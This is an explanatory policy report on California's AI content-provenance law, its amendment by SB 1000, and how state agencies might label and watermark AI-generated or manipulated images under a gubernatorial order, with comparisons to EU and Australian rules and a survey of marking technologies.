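Sections 22757.2 and 22757.3 of the AI Transparency Act, which the guidance must match, require companies that make GenAI systems to put a hidden record in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and to give the public a free tool for reading it. When Newsom signed the Order, the sections also required companies to offer users a visible label, but SB 1000 removed that requirement and changed much of the rest. Neither version sets requirements for agencies that only use image generators.

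### The two sections in March 2026

Both sections come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for online platforms and camera makers but did not change these two sections. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* (2025), which the site checked on 7 September 2026, still has the original wording. Companies had to comply from 2 August, and SB 1000 replaced the text 59 days later.

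The duties applied to a "covered provider", meaning a person who creates, codes or otherwise produces a GenAI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users.

Under section 22757.2, each covered provider had to offer a free "AI detection tool". A resident who saw a picture of a burning hospital online could upload the file or paste its web address into one company's tool to find out whether that company's system had made or altered it. A negative result would not rule out AI generation or alteration, because the picture might have come from a different company's system. The tool had to report what it found about the type of system that made the file, but it could not report anything that could identify the user who made it. The company could not keep her upload longer than it needed to comply with the section.

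Section 22757.3 set the requirements for the marks. The company had to offer a manifest disclosure, or visible label, and the person making the picture decided whether to use it. The label had to identify the content as AI-generated. It also had to be clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium, understandable to a reasonable person and, as far as technology allowed, permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

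The latent disclosure was compulsory. It had to convey four pieces of information, either directly or through a link to a permanent website, as far as was technically feasible and reasonable:

- the covered provider's name
- which GenAI system it was, with its version number
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The disclosure had to be detectable by the company's own tool, consistent with industry standards, and hard to remove.

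The 2024 wording required companies to offer the visible label for content their systems "created or altered", but required the hidden record only for content they "created". A company therefore arguably had no duty to add the hidden record to a real photograph in which its system had replaced a grey sky with a blue one. The Order covers "significantly manipulated" images, so on this point it was broader than the statute it cited.

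A company that licensed its system to another business had to require by contract that the business keep the hidden marks working. If the company learned that a licensee had disabled them, it had 96 hours to revoke the license.

A covered provider that broke these rules owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation, so a breach lasting 30 days would cost $150,000. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue for the penalty. Morgan Lewis noted that the Act creates no private right of action, so members of the public could not sue under it.

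### What SB 1000 changed

Senator Becker's amending bill met little resistance. The Senate passed it by 33 votes to 1, and no organization had registered opposition by June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), differs from the March version in these ways:

| | March 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
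|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Makers of publicly accessible GenAI systems with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Makers of any publicly accessible GenAI system |
| Free tool | "AI detection tool" | "Disclosure verification tool", which may belong to a third party |
| Personal information in the tool's results | Never | Only if the person it concerns expressly consents |
| Visible label | Company must offer it as an option | No provision |
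| Content that needs a hidden disclosure | Content the system created | Content the system created or altered, except by "minor modification" |
| Information in the disclosure | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier | The same, plus whether the system created or altered the content; from 2029, also whether the system is mainly assistive technology |
| Durability | Hard to remove | Hard to remove or tamper with |
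| Standards | "Consistent with" widely accepted industry standards | "Compliant or interoperable with" widely recognized industry standards |
| Licensee disables the marks | Company revokes the license within 96 hours | Company ends the license or sends a notice within 72 hours; after a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix or stop using the system and report back |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation for providers; court orders against licensees | $5,000 per violation for any violator; $50,000 for falsely presenting a system as assistive technology |
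| Exempt products | Video games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences without user-generated content | Video games without user-generated content; assistive technology until 2029 |

The old threshold of a million users exempted small developers. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) explains that the bill removed the threshold so that people who download and modify open-source systems would also have to include disclosures. This helps agencies because a small design company's image generator now has to mark its output too, if the public can use it.

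It is less clear whether the duty covers editions that companies sell only to organizations, which agencies often buy. TechNet, a technology industry group, asked legislators to exempt business customers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final text contains no such exemption. The duty therefore probably covers an office edition of a system that is also open to the public, but a system sold only to organizations may not be "publicly accessible".

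The tool's new name is more accurate, since "AI detection" could suggest software that judges whether a picture looks artificial. The new text also lets a company send users to somebody else's tool, if that tool can read the company's disclosures and users can easily find it. If several companies chose the same tool, the resident with the hospital picture could check the picture against all of their systems at once.

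SB 1000 makes the hidden disclosure requirement stricter in most respects but looser in one. The 2024 text always required the company to include a disclosure, and technical feasibility limited only what it had to contain and how durable it had to be. Now the whole duty applies "to the extent it is technically feasible", so a company could argue that it need not mark a format for which no workable method exists.

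The "minor modification" exception came with the extension to altered content. It covers sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, file format conversion, noise removal, and changes to brightness, contrast or color. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, warned that the descriptions of these edits were ambiguous, but the final list is nearly the same as the one it criticized.

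SB 1000 also stops pending lawsuits over conduct that no longer violates the Act. A city attorney who had sued a company in August for not offering a visible label would have to drop the case.

### Why the visible label went

Legislators heard several arguments against visible labels. The Senate committee reported concerns that the labels would be easy to fake and could confuse users. Becker argued that they create a "binary signal", in which people distrust labeled content and assume unlabeled content is authentic, whether or not they are right. ForensicVB LLC, a supporter of the bill, wrote that offenders reportedly label real child abuse images as AI-generated so that investigators will look at other material first.

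CITED objected to the change, arguing that a visible label is still the easiest way for a consumer to learn where content came from, and that in the vast majority of cases this benefit outweighs the risk of misleading people. It also noted that Washington State's legislature had adopted a similar law that kept the visible option.

The arguments about faking are weaker for a state agency than for an anonymous user. Someone who sees a label on a department's website knows who put it there, and the department has no obvious reason to label a real photograph as artificial. Becker's point about unlabeled content does apply to agencies. If a department labels its AI picture of a flood but forgets to label one of a wildfire, some residents may mistake the wildfire picture for a photograph. But that risk is more a reason to label images consistently than to stop labeling them.

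### Turning duties on makers into advice for users

The Governor of California's press release describes the planned guidance as "consistent with state law", which could mean only that the guidance must not contradict the Act. But the Act gives ordinary users of GenAI systems no duties, so almost any advice to agencies would pass that test. The Order's own wording, "in line with the requirements outlined in" the two sections, suggests something more: CDT should find an equivalent, for a body that uses these systems, of what the Act asks of their makers. It could do so along these lines:

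| Duty on the maker | Possible advice to an agency |
|---|---|
| Include a hidden disclosure | Choose a generator that adds one |
| Make the disclosure hard to remove | Check that it is still in the finished file |
| Offer a free verification tool | Link to the maker's tool from the page that shows the image |
| Notify licensees of their obligations | Put matching terms in contracts with design firms |

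The transportation department's road-safety poster uses an AI-generated picture of a wrecked car. The image generator puts a disclosure in the file, and an employee then opens the picture in another program, adds the slogan and saves a new copy. Before posting the copy, she could upload it to the generator's verification tool. If the tool found no disclosure, she would know it had been lost and could try saving the file differently.

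Even an intact disclosure identifies the maker of the tool, not the agency that publishes the picture. If a prankster used the same generator to make a fake road-closure notice, the file would contain the same kinds of information. A resident could use the disclosure to learn which system made each picture, but not which picture came from the agency. For official images, the publisher may matter more than the tool, since people act on these images because they trust the source.

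The Act does not stop an agency from adding its own name, which is probably not personal information. SB 1000 allows verification tools to show even personal information with consent, which the Senate committee explained as a way for people to get credit for their work. But neither section requires a publisher's name, so CDT would have to base advice to include one on the Order's other standard, "industry best practices".

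CDT also has less statutory text to copy for visible labels. In July it could have taken the criteria for a manifest disclosure almost word for word and told agencies to make labels clear, conspicuous and suited to the medium, but those criteria are no longer in the statute. An agency that followed only the current text could publish the poster with a hidden record and no caption, and a driver who saw the printed copy at a rest stop would have no easy way to learn that the crash never happened.

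SB 1000 ends a company's duty to offer visible labels but does not prohibit them. In its findings, the Legislature warns against "conflicting" visible and hidden information, so a caption that matches the hidden record would be consistent with those findings. SB 896 still requires a visible disclaimer on some agency videos.

### The March text or the amended text?

The Order cites the two sections by number without adding "as amended", so CDT has to decide whether it refers to the March 2026 text, which included the visible label, or the current text, which omits it.

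California courts have a rule for similar questions about statutes. *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres, Inc.* (Schauer, 1948) concerned a state law that let Japanese nationals lease land to the extent that "any treaty now existing" allowed. The treaty with Japan ended in January 1940, and a theater company with mostly Japanese shareholders signed a new lease that September. The landlord argued that the lease was void, but the court upheld it because the state law had incorporated the treaty's terms as they stood when the law was passed, and the end of the treaty did not change them.

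Under the decision, a statute that adopts particular provisions of another law takes them "in the form in which they exist at the time of the reference", unless it clearly expresses a different intention. A statute that refers to a general body of law takes that law as it changes over time. Two section numbers look like a specific reference, so simply applying the rule would incorporate the March text without later amendments.

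Later courts have applied the rule less mechanically. In *In re Jovan B.* (1993), the Supreme Court of California considered a juvenile justice law that cited two sections on adult sentencing. The court also applied later additions to the adult rules, because legislators had wanted the two systems to stay parallel and could not have expected to amend the juvenile law every time the adult one changed. In *People v. Rojas* (2023), Liu reached a similar result for a ballot measure that cited a single subdivision of the Penal Code. He wrote that specific wording "is not necessarily dispositive" and noted that the same measure had expressly limited some of its other references to a fixed version of the law.

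The rule also concerns statutes, whereas the Order is an executive order. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* describes executive orders as "policy directives to state agencies". A court might still apply the same reasoning to the Order, but it would be looking for the governor's intention rather than the Legislature's.

The current text is favored by section 12 of the Business and Professions Code, as given in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), under which a reference to any part of the code covers later amendments. Section 12 does not settle the matter, because section 8, in Justia's *2014 California Code* (2014), limits such provisions to interpreting the code itself.

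The evidence of Newsom's intention also favors the current text, though not conclusively. He used no words that would limit the reference to the version then in force, and he tied the guidance to industry practice, which changes. A draft of SB 1000 dated 26 March, four days before he signed the Order, proposed dropping the visible label, so his office could have known that the sections might soon change. It would also be odd for agencies to follow rules that the makers of their tools no longer have to follow. On the other hand, he could easily have added "as amended". The Legislature had also never amended these two sections, so he had less reason to expect change than the voters in *Rojas*, who had cited a definition with a long history of revision.

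A court is unlikely to decide the question, since the Order gives nobody a right to sue. The question also made no difference on 28 July, when the guidance was due and only one version existed. If CDT revises the guidance, it could avoid the question by following both versions, advising agencies to keep a hidden disclosure that meets the new standard and add a visible label that meets the old criteria.

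### Could an agency be a covered provider?

The state already offers the public a GenAI system, AskCA, and the Order calls for a pilot website or application that uses GenAI. If an agency counts as the maker of such a system, the Act's duties could apply to it directly, whatever the guidance recommends.

Before SB 1000, the threshold of a million monthly users would have excluded most state systems. Now a small pilot could qualify if the public can use it. Poppy would not, because only state employees have access.

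A department is probably not a "person" under the Act, but the text does not rule it out. Neither the Act nor the general provisions at the start of the Business and Professions Code defines the word. The broad purpose of SB 1000, to reach every publicly accessible system, supports including public bodies, as does their absence from the list of exemptions. But the enforcement provisions fit public bodies poorly, because the attorney general would have to sue another part of the state for a penalty, or a city attorney would have to sue a state department. The Legislature also dealt with agencies' own use of GenAI separately, in SB 896.

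To be covered, an agency must also have created, coded or "otherwise produced" the system. An agency that trained its own model would clearly meet this test. If it only added its name and some instructions to a company's model, the company would more naturally count as the producer, and the agency might instead be a licensee. In that case, the company would have to notify the agency of its obligations. If the company learned that the agency had then changed the system so that it stopped adding disclosures, and sent a notice, the agency would have 96 hours to restore the disclosures or stop using the system, and to report which it had done.

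Even if the agency were a covered provider, the statute would have little effect on a chatbot that produces only text, because the disclosure duty covers only images, video and audio. Whether the agency is covered would matter more if the chatbot answered aloud or drew a map of evacuation routes. An agency planning such a feature could avoid most of the uncertainty by using a company's system that already adds the disclosures, leaving them switched on, and giving users a clear link to a verification tool that can read them.

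## Which images and videos count as AI-generated or significantly manipulated?

A picture that an AI system makes from a prompt is plainly AI-generated, whether it shows a lifelike flood or a cartoon recycling bin. Deciding when an edited photograph or video is "significantly manipulated" is harder, because the Order gives no test for "significantly" and does not mention AI beside "manipulated". Unless CDT has settled these points in its guidance, agencies have to look elsewhere for a definition. The definitions used in California, the European Union and Australia often lead to different answers about the same image.

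### The definitions CDT could borrow

| Definition | Must AI be involved? | Must the result look real? | Which edits fall outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Transparency Act, since September 2026 | Yes | No | Eight listed kinds, however large their effect |
| "Deepfake" in Government Code section 11547.5 | Yes | Yes | Any that do not show people saying or doing things they did not, without their consent |
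| "Digital content forgery" in the same section | No | No | Any made without intent to mislead |
| "Synthetic content" in AB 3211, a 2024 bill | Yes | No | Any that leave the apparent content and meaning much the same |
| "Deep fake" in the EU's AI Act | Yes | Yes | Any that hardly affect whether the result seems authentic or truthful |
| Australian guidance | Yes | No | None outright, though the smallest may need no mark |

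The AI Transparency Act is the strongest candidate for a definition, because paragraph 5 cites it. In the current text, as published by CalMatters, the exception for a "minor modification" depends on the kind of edit, not its effect. An employee could use an AI tool to turn a grey sky deep orange, making a suburb appear to be under wildfire smoke, and the edit would be minor because it only changes color. The exception does not list erasing a speck of dust, so that edit would count as an alteration.

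Section 11547.5 of the Government Code defined "deepfake" and "digital content forgery" for a study of deepfakes by the secretary of GovOps. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11547.5*, a deepfake had to falsely appear authentic and show people saying or doing things they had not, without their consent. An AI picture of an empty street under water would not qualify, since it shows no people. "Digital content forgery" covered any technology, so it included edits by hand. But it required "the intent to mislead", so an agency that used this definition would never have to mark an image it published in good faith.

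Both definitions had probably lapsed before Newsom signed the Order. The section was due to expire on 1 January 2025, and CalMatters' *AB 2885* (2024) shows that the Legislature kept that date when it amended the section in September 2024. CDT could still copy the wording, though the section called for the secretary to recommend changes to both.

California's closest match for "significantly manipulated" is in AB 3211, a bill the Legislature did not enact. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) describes the bill as covering content that a GenAI system had produced or "significantly modified". The bill treated changes as minor if they did not significantly change "the perceived content or meaning". Under that test, the orange sky would need a mark but the speck of dust would not. The drawback is that someone has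 to judge whether each edit changes the picture's meaning, whereas anyone can check an edit against a list.

#### The European rule

The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold for visible labels than for hidden marks. Article 50(2) requires makers of AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in most of what their systems generate or substantially alter. Article 50(4) requires a disclosure that people can see or hear, but for images, audio and video it applies only to deepfakes. That duty falls on the organizations that use the systems ("deployers"), including public authorities. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, the day California's Act became operative.

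A deepfake under the EU law must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, interpret "existing" to include whatever could plausibly exist. A lifelike image of a flood on an invented street can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a dragon over Sacramento can't. Content can be a deepfake even if its publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deepfake, but the context and the expected audience also matter.

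Article 50(4) is more lenient about deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The publisher must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not interfere with people's enjoyment of the work. The European Commission interprets this leniency strictly, so the ordinary labeling rule applies if a work both informs and entertains.

CDT has some reason to look to Europe. The experts who led work on the marking rules in the EU's voluntary code of practice called those rules "aligned" with California's Act, in a statement published by Senator Josh Becker's office. The EU law might also apply to California directly, because it covers deployers abroad who expect people in the EU to see their content. The Commission gives posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example. But European regulators seem unlikely to pursue an American state over a road-safety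 poster.

#### The Australian scale

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the Australian government for businesses. Businesses choose among labels, metadata and watermarks based on how much harm the content could do and how much AI was involved in making it, with no single cut-off. Retouching a photo for an internal website needs none of the three. AI-enhanced pictures in digital marketing may need a label and metadata, and AI-enhanced medical images probably need all three.

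The scale would put many official images fairly high, because the centre tells businesses to consider whether people will see the content as authoritative. It is also a little inconsistent, because the centre says that fully AI-generated artwork will probably need all three marks, but generally advises adapting the marks to the context when AI involvement is high and the potential harm is low.

### Does the manipulation have to involve AI?

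Suppose an employee uses editing software without AI to copy part of a crowd and paste it over the empty seats in a photo of a public meeting. The picture is significantly manipulated in any ordinary sense, and it misleads people as much as an AI version would. On a literal reading of paragraph 5, the guidance should cover this picture too.

Other laws cover images regardless of the tool used to make them. In another bill analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the state's election law defines a deepfake as media "digitally created or modified" to look authentic. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, lists prominent marking of deceptive images among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks. The European Commission explains that this applies whether or not the images were made with AI.

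However, limiting "significantly manipulated" to manipulation by AI is probably closer to what Newsom meant, even though he did not write that limit into the Order. His other instructions mostly concern AI, and the two statutory sections in paragraph 5 concern only GenAI systems. The EU's definition of a deepfake also uses nearly the same grammar, "AI-generated or manipulated", and the Commission takes "manipulated" to mean manipulated by AI.

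CDT would still have a practical reason to include edits made by hand. Editing programs now mix AI tools with older ones, and a press officer who clicks a button to remove an object may not know which kind she used, but she can easily say what changed in the picture. But a hand-edited photo might have no automatic hidden mark, so the agency would have to add a mark or caption itself.

### Nine test cases

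The table below assumes that an agency used a GenAI tool unless otherwise stated. "Yes" under the AI Transparency Act means the maker of a covered tool must include a hidden disclosure. "Yes" under the EU rule means the publisher must add a visible or audible one. The Australian entries apply the centre's advice for businesses to public bodies.

| Case | AI Transparency Act | California's expired "deepfake" definition | EU deepfake rule | Australian guidance |
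|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped or color-corrected photo | No | No | No | Probably no mark |
| Photo with a bystander removed | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Perhaps a label |
| Upscaled frame of a wildfire | Probably no | No | Only if the added detail misleads | A label, probably with other marks |
| Cartoon in a leaflet | Yes | No | No | Label and hidden marks |
| Official's speech lip-synced into Spanish, with consent | Yes | No | Yes | Label and hidden marks |
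| Real footage with a synthetic narrator | Yes | No | Unclear | Depends on the subject |
| Contractor's advertisement with a lifelike AI patient | Yes | Probably no | Yes, usually for the contractor | Label from the contractor |
| Fake republished to debunk it | No new duty | No, if clearly marked as false | No | Not addressed |
| Lifelike satirical image of a politician | Yes | Yes, if people could believe it | Yes, in a lighter form | Probably a label and hidden marks |

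None of these would be a "digital content forgery" by the agency, as long as it did not mean to mislead anyone.

**Cropping and color correction.** An agency that straightens and brightens a photo has not significantly manipulated it, so the Order gives no reason to mark it. Cropping out half of a confrontation, however, is significant manipulation. The Act exempts every crop, but the European Commission exempts only "minor cropping" and says extreme color changes need a hidden mark if they alter the message. The European approach fits the word "significantly" better.

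Removing a stranger from the background of a ribbon-cutting photo changes nothing that matters. The Commission gives removing a passer-by as an example of an edit that may not create a deepfake. But if the stranger was holding a protest sign, the edited photo gives a false account of the event, and the agency should treat it as significantly manipulated. The Act doesn't make this distinction, because its list of minor edits doesn't include removing a person.

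**The upscaled wildfire frame.** A fire department uses AI to enlarge a blurry video frame, and the program adds detail that the camera did not record. The Act exempts scaling and sharpening, but it is doubtful whether those words cover invented detail. A sharper tree line is harmless, but flames that seem to touch a particular roof could affect whether residents leave home. The closest Australian example is an AI-enhanced medical scan, where a small change could alter a diagnosis. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre recommends the label "Image enhanced by AI" for it. A department that publishes such a frame during a fire should label it under the Order, and could show the original beside it.

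The Order covers even a trivial cartoon in a leaflet if AI generated it, because "significantly" limits only "manipulated". CDT could still decide that a small credit line is the appropriate mark. The EU rule would not cover the cartoon, but it would cover a lifelike image of a family at a kitchen table, because such a family could plausibly exist.

An official might record a speech in English and let an AI program clone her voice and reshape her lips so that she seems to give it in Spanish. Because she consented, the video falls outside California's expired definition. Consent makes no difference under the EU rule, and the Commission counts a realistic AI avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deepfake. The Australian centre recommends extensive marking when AI is used to change a prominent speaker's language.

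California law also defines a "digital replica", and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes the definition in its analysis of SB 1111. The definition includes a recording of a real performance if someone has materially altered its "fundamental character". It is debatable whether a faithful translation does that. Under the Order's wording, which is easier to apply, the video is significantly manipulated because the program has replaced both her voice and her lip movements.

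If a transportation department adds an AI-generated narrator to real footage of a closed highway, the Act covers the result because a GenAI system created the audio. The Order mentions only images and video, but a soundtrack is ordinarily part of a video. Adding a generic narrator probably does not manipulate the footage significantly, but replacing an engineer's words with a clone of his voice does. The generic voice's status under EU rules is uncertain. The Commission's examples exclude AI voices for fictional characters when nobody is deceived about who is speaking, but people may mistake a realistic narrator for a real person.

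If a health department hires a firm to promote vaccination and the firm uses AI to generate an image of a smiling patient, the Order's wording covers that image even though a contractor made it. In Europe, the duty to label would depend on who controls the use of AI. An organization is a deployer if it has contractors operate an AI system under its control, but not if it merely commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the firm uses AI. The Australian centre advises the advertising firm to label its work for the client as "Enhanced by AI" and leaves the public label to the client. That would be weak advice for a state agency, because patients might never learn about the AI even if the firm told the department.

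An emergency office might find a fake picture of a collapsing dam online and republish it to warn residents that it is fake. In Europe the office would not be a deployer, since it did not use AI to make the picture. The Order is not limited to images an agency creates, so it arguably covers this one. An "AI-generated" label would be inadequate, because it would not tell residents that the dam is intact. The office needs to put the word "false" across the picture itself, where it is harder to crop out than a caption. It can do this without knowing whether the forger used AI.

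Suppose the governor's press office posts a lifelike AI picture of a political opponent as a king asleep on a throne. Europe's lighter labeling rule could apply if the picture were obviously satirical. The European Commission gives a similar example of a politician in a scene that humorously criticizes his policies. If the press office's post also announced a policy, the ordinary labeling rule would apply because the post's informative purpose would outweigh its satirical one.

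The Order has no exception for satire, so its wording covers the picture, although CDT could decide that a discreet label is "appropriate". The guidance may not apply to the press office, because the governor's own office is not clearly a "department" or "agency". An ordinary department might not be allowed to make such a picture at all, because the state's acceptable-use rules already ban at least some AI "spoofs".

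### Broad or narrow labeling?

If agencies put the same visible label on every image made or edited with AI, residents will see it on a brightened portrait, a cartoon and an invented flood, and will learn little from it about whether a pictured event happened. Broad labeling could also do harm in an emergency. If a department used AI to reduce noise in a real photo of a fire and labeled the photo "AI", people might think the fire was fake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2024 about false claims that real evidence is synthetic, and careless labels would make such claims easier.

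Narrow labeling leaves more to the judgment of the employee who publishes the picture. She knows that it is artificial and may overestimate how obvious that is. If she omits the label, residents may assume the picture is authentic, as Becker warned. The European Commission tells publishers to consider children, older people and others who know little about AI when these groups are likely to see the content. State agencies serve all of them, so they would have to label more than a business with a specialist audience.

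CDT could avoid much of this conflict by using separate thresholds for hidden marks and visible labels, as the EU does. Agencies would keep hidden marks in everything that AI generated or substantially altered, since these marks don't clutter the picture. They would add visible labels when people could mistake the content for a real recording, or when an edit had changed what a recording appears to show. Experiments would need to test how much such labels help.

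The label's wording can also help distinguish content that AI created from content it altered. AB 3211 would have required large platforms to label content as fully synthetic, partially synthetic or nonsynthetic, with further labels for minor modifications and missing watermarks. Five categories may be too many for a poster, and the Australian centre warns that a range of notices may confuse the public. Two categories would match SB 1000, which now requires the file to record whether the system created or altered the content. The label on the road-safety poster would read "Created with AI", and the one on the Spanish speech could read "Voice and lips altered with AI".

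The cartoon recycling bin would then have only a hidden mark, which would satisfy the EU rule but not a literal reading of section 4986.10 of the State Administrative Manual. CDT would have to amend or clarify section 4986.10 before it could safely tell agencies to leave cartoons unlabeled.

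## How can an agency mark an image or video, and does the mark last?

An agency can put a visible label on a picture, attach signed metadata to the file, and use a generator that hides a watermark in the pixels. Any of these marks may be lost before the picture reaches a resident's phone. Uploading a file often strips its metadata, cropping can remove a label, and heavy editing can weaken a watermark. By late 2026 the largest AI companies were combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark, so that one might survive if the other was lost. Residents would not notice either one, so the agency has to add any visible label itself.

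### Visible labels

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's voluntary code ("the EU Code"), has the most detailed instructions for labels. They are written for organizations that publish deepfakes, but an agency could follow them for any lifelike AI picture. The label's main element is "AI" in capital letters. It normally goes inside the image, in a place that other text or buttons will not cover, such as the top right corner. People should notice it without clicking on anything. A caption beside the picture on a web page is less useful because it is lost when someone saves the picture and shares it.

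The letters "AI" don't show what the AI did, so the EU also offers free icons that add "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several EU countries, icons with one of these words were significantly more noticeable and clearer, though the EU Code gives no figures. The Code also encourages publishers to describe the change, for example by noting that AI altered a face.

Under the EU Code, a video's label has to appear at the beginning, at regular intervals where possible, and after any interruption such as an advertising break. This makes people who join a live stream late or see a short clip more likely to see the label. The Code encourages publishers to keep the label on screen throughout the video, or throughout the AI-made part, but does not require it. SB 896 requires its disclaimer to stay on screen for the whole video. An agency that keeps the label on screen throughout would meet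 both standards for timing.

A label in the pixels doesn't help a blind resident who uses a screen reader, which reads the text of a web page aloud. The EU Code calls for labels that screen readers and other assistive technology can detect, and for audio descriptions or similar cues. On a website, the agency could start the picture's alternative text (the description that a screen reader speaks) with "AI-generated image of". In a video, a narrator could say at the start that the video is AI-generated. A high-contrast visible label helps people with limited color vision.

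### Signed metadata

An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, develops the C2PA standard. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a review of existing research for the European Commission, explains how it works:

1. The image generator writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file, such as the name of the AI model and the time it made the picture.
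2. The generator computes a hash of the picture, a short code derived from the file's contents, and puts it in the manifest. Even a small change to the picture would produce a different hash.
3. The company signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only it should have.
4. Later, checking software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It uses the company's public key to verify the signature, and checks whether the company is on a list of trusted signers.

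If someone turns the grey sky in the picture orange, the hashes no longer match, and if they change "AI-generated" in the manifest to "photograph", the signature fails. But if they delete the whole manifest, the software has nothing to check, and the file looks like any other picture without credentials.

Editing programs that support C2PA can add their own signed manifests, so a file can carry a history of its changes. Programs that don't support it may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the edited picture.

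A valid signature shows who signed the statements, but not whether they are true. Fritz notes that C2PA does not require anyone to verify the statements. He also objects that signing certificates can be expensive and that the specification allows expired or revoked ones. The records are often over 10 kilobytes and sometimes larger than the picture itself, which gives image hosts a reason to strip them.

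An agency could also sign its own pictures. Fritz gives the example of a news organization that signs a picture on publication, even if nobody signed it earlier. The signature would supply the publisher's name, which the AI Transparency Act's hidden disclosure omits.

It can be difficult to get checking tools to accept the signature. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app may treat credentials as invalid if they come from a product that is not on C2PA's list of conforming products. The app also cannot read credentials stored separately from the file. A department would therefore be wise to sign with a listed product and keep the credentials inside the file. Fritz describes a simpler alternative called SEAL, in which the signer publishes its public key in the internet's domain name system. This would let a department tie its signature to its own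 web address, but Google's help page doesn't list SEAL among the technologies that Gemini checks.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark needs an embedder that hides a pattern in the picture, a secret key that determines the pattern, and a detector that checks for it. The embedder can slightly alter the pixels of a finished picture or add the pattern while the AI is making the picture. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Fritz describes a method called Tree-Ring that puts a pattern of rings into that starting noise. The detector runs the process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the noise, then checks it for the rings.

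Some watermarks reduce the quality or variety of pictures. Tree-Ring can do both, and Fritz warns that a neural network can easily learn its pattern. A picture watermarked with Gaussian Shading looks no different from an ordinary one, but pictures made with the same key vary less than they should. The newer PRC watermark avoids this by varying the starting noise for each picture. For video, developers can train the embedder and detector together on damaged footage, so that the detector learns to find the pattern after cropping or compression.

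#### False alarms and misses

The detector rarely finds a perfect match, so its designers have to decide how close a match is close enough. Suppose a watermark consists of 100 tiny signals, each either on or off. In an ordinary photograph, each signal matches by chance half the time, so about 50 match. In a watermarked picture that someone has compressed and resized, suppose each signal has a 75% chance of surviving as a match, so about 75 match. A detector then checks 100,000 real photographs and 1,000 of these damaged watermarked pictures:

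| Matches needed to report a watermark | False alarms among 100,000 real photographs | Misses among 1,000 watermarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 2,800 | Fewer than 1 |
| 70 | About 4 | About 100 |

These figures are for a hypothetical detector whose signals match independently of one another. With the lower threshold, the detector catches nearly every watermarked picture, but almost three-quarters of the pictures it flags are real photographs. With the higher threshold, a positive result is very reliable, but the detector misses about a tenth of the watermarked pictures.

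Fritz considers a low rate of false alarms essential. That makes sense for official images, since a false alarm could lead residents to dismiss a real photograph of a fire. But it also means that a negative result proves little. When OpenAI's public tool finds no mark, the result leaves open whether OpenAI's systems made the picture, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google is less careful. Its help page says that if a picture lacks its watermark, SynthID, Google's AI did not create or edit it, but Google also concedes there that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations.

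Google also warns that very simple or abstract pictures may not have enough detail to carry a watermark, and that small edits may not add a detectable one. A cartoon recycling bin in an agency leaflet might therefore have no invisible watermark, even if the generator normally adds one. Without a visible label, its only mark would be signed metadata.

Another drawback of watermarks that tolerate editing is that they may not reveal the edits. If someone changed the words on a department's AI-generated poster, the watermark could still correctly show that AI made the picture, but it would not show the alteration. The hash in the signed metadata would reveal the change, unless that person had removed the metadata. Determined people can also remove some watermarks or forge them on pictures that AI did not make.

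### Fingerprints and logs

If a picture has lost all its marks, an agency may still be able to identify it from a stored fingerprint, which is a compact description of what the picture looks like. Unlike the hash in signed metadata, a fingerprint changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so software can match an altered copy to an entry in a database. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) gives the example of YouTube's Content ID, which uses fingerprints to find copyrighted material. The paper adds that a fingerprint or watermark can also help recover metadata that a file has lost.

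A log is a record of what a system has produced. The EU Code treats fingerprints and logs as optional and accepts neither as sufficient alone. It also limits such records to the output, partly to protect users' privacy. An agency publishes far fewer pictures than an AI company generates, so it could keep its own log with the original file, the tool, the date and the published version. If a journalist asked whether a cropped picture came from the agency, an employee could check the log.

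These records work only for pictures that someone has put in the database. Forensic detection, in which software looks for traces of AI in an unmarked picture, does not need a database entry, but the EU Code's drafters did not consider it mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

### What "industry best practices" meant in 2026

The EU Code is probably the best single statement of what the Order's "industry best practices" meant in 2026. It was still in draft when Newsom signed the Order, and Bontcheva and colleagues published the final version on 10 June, about seven weeks before CDT's deadline.

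For images and video, the EU Code requires companies that sign it to use at least two kinds of hidden mark, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets the EU AI Act's requirement that marking be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Metadata can hold a lot of information but is easy to lose, while a watermark holds less but is harder to separate from the picture. A company may use a single technique if it can show that the results are at least as good.

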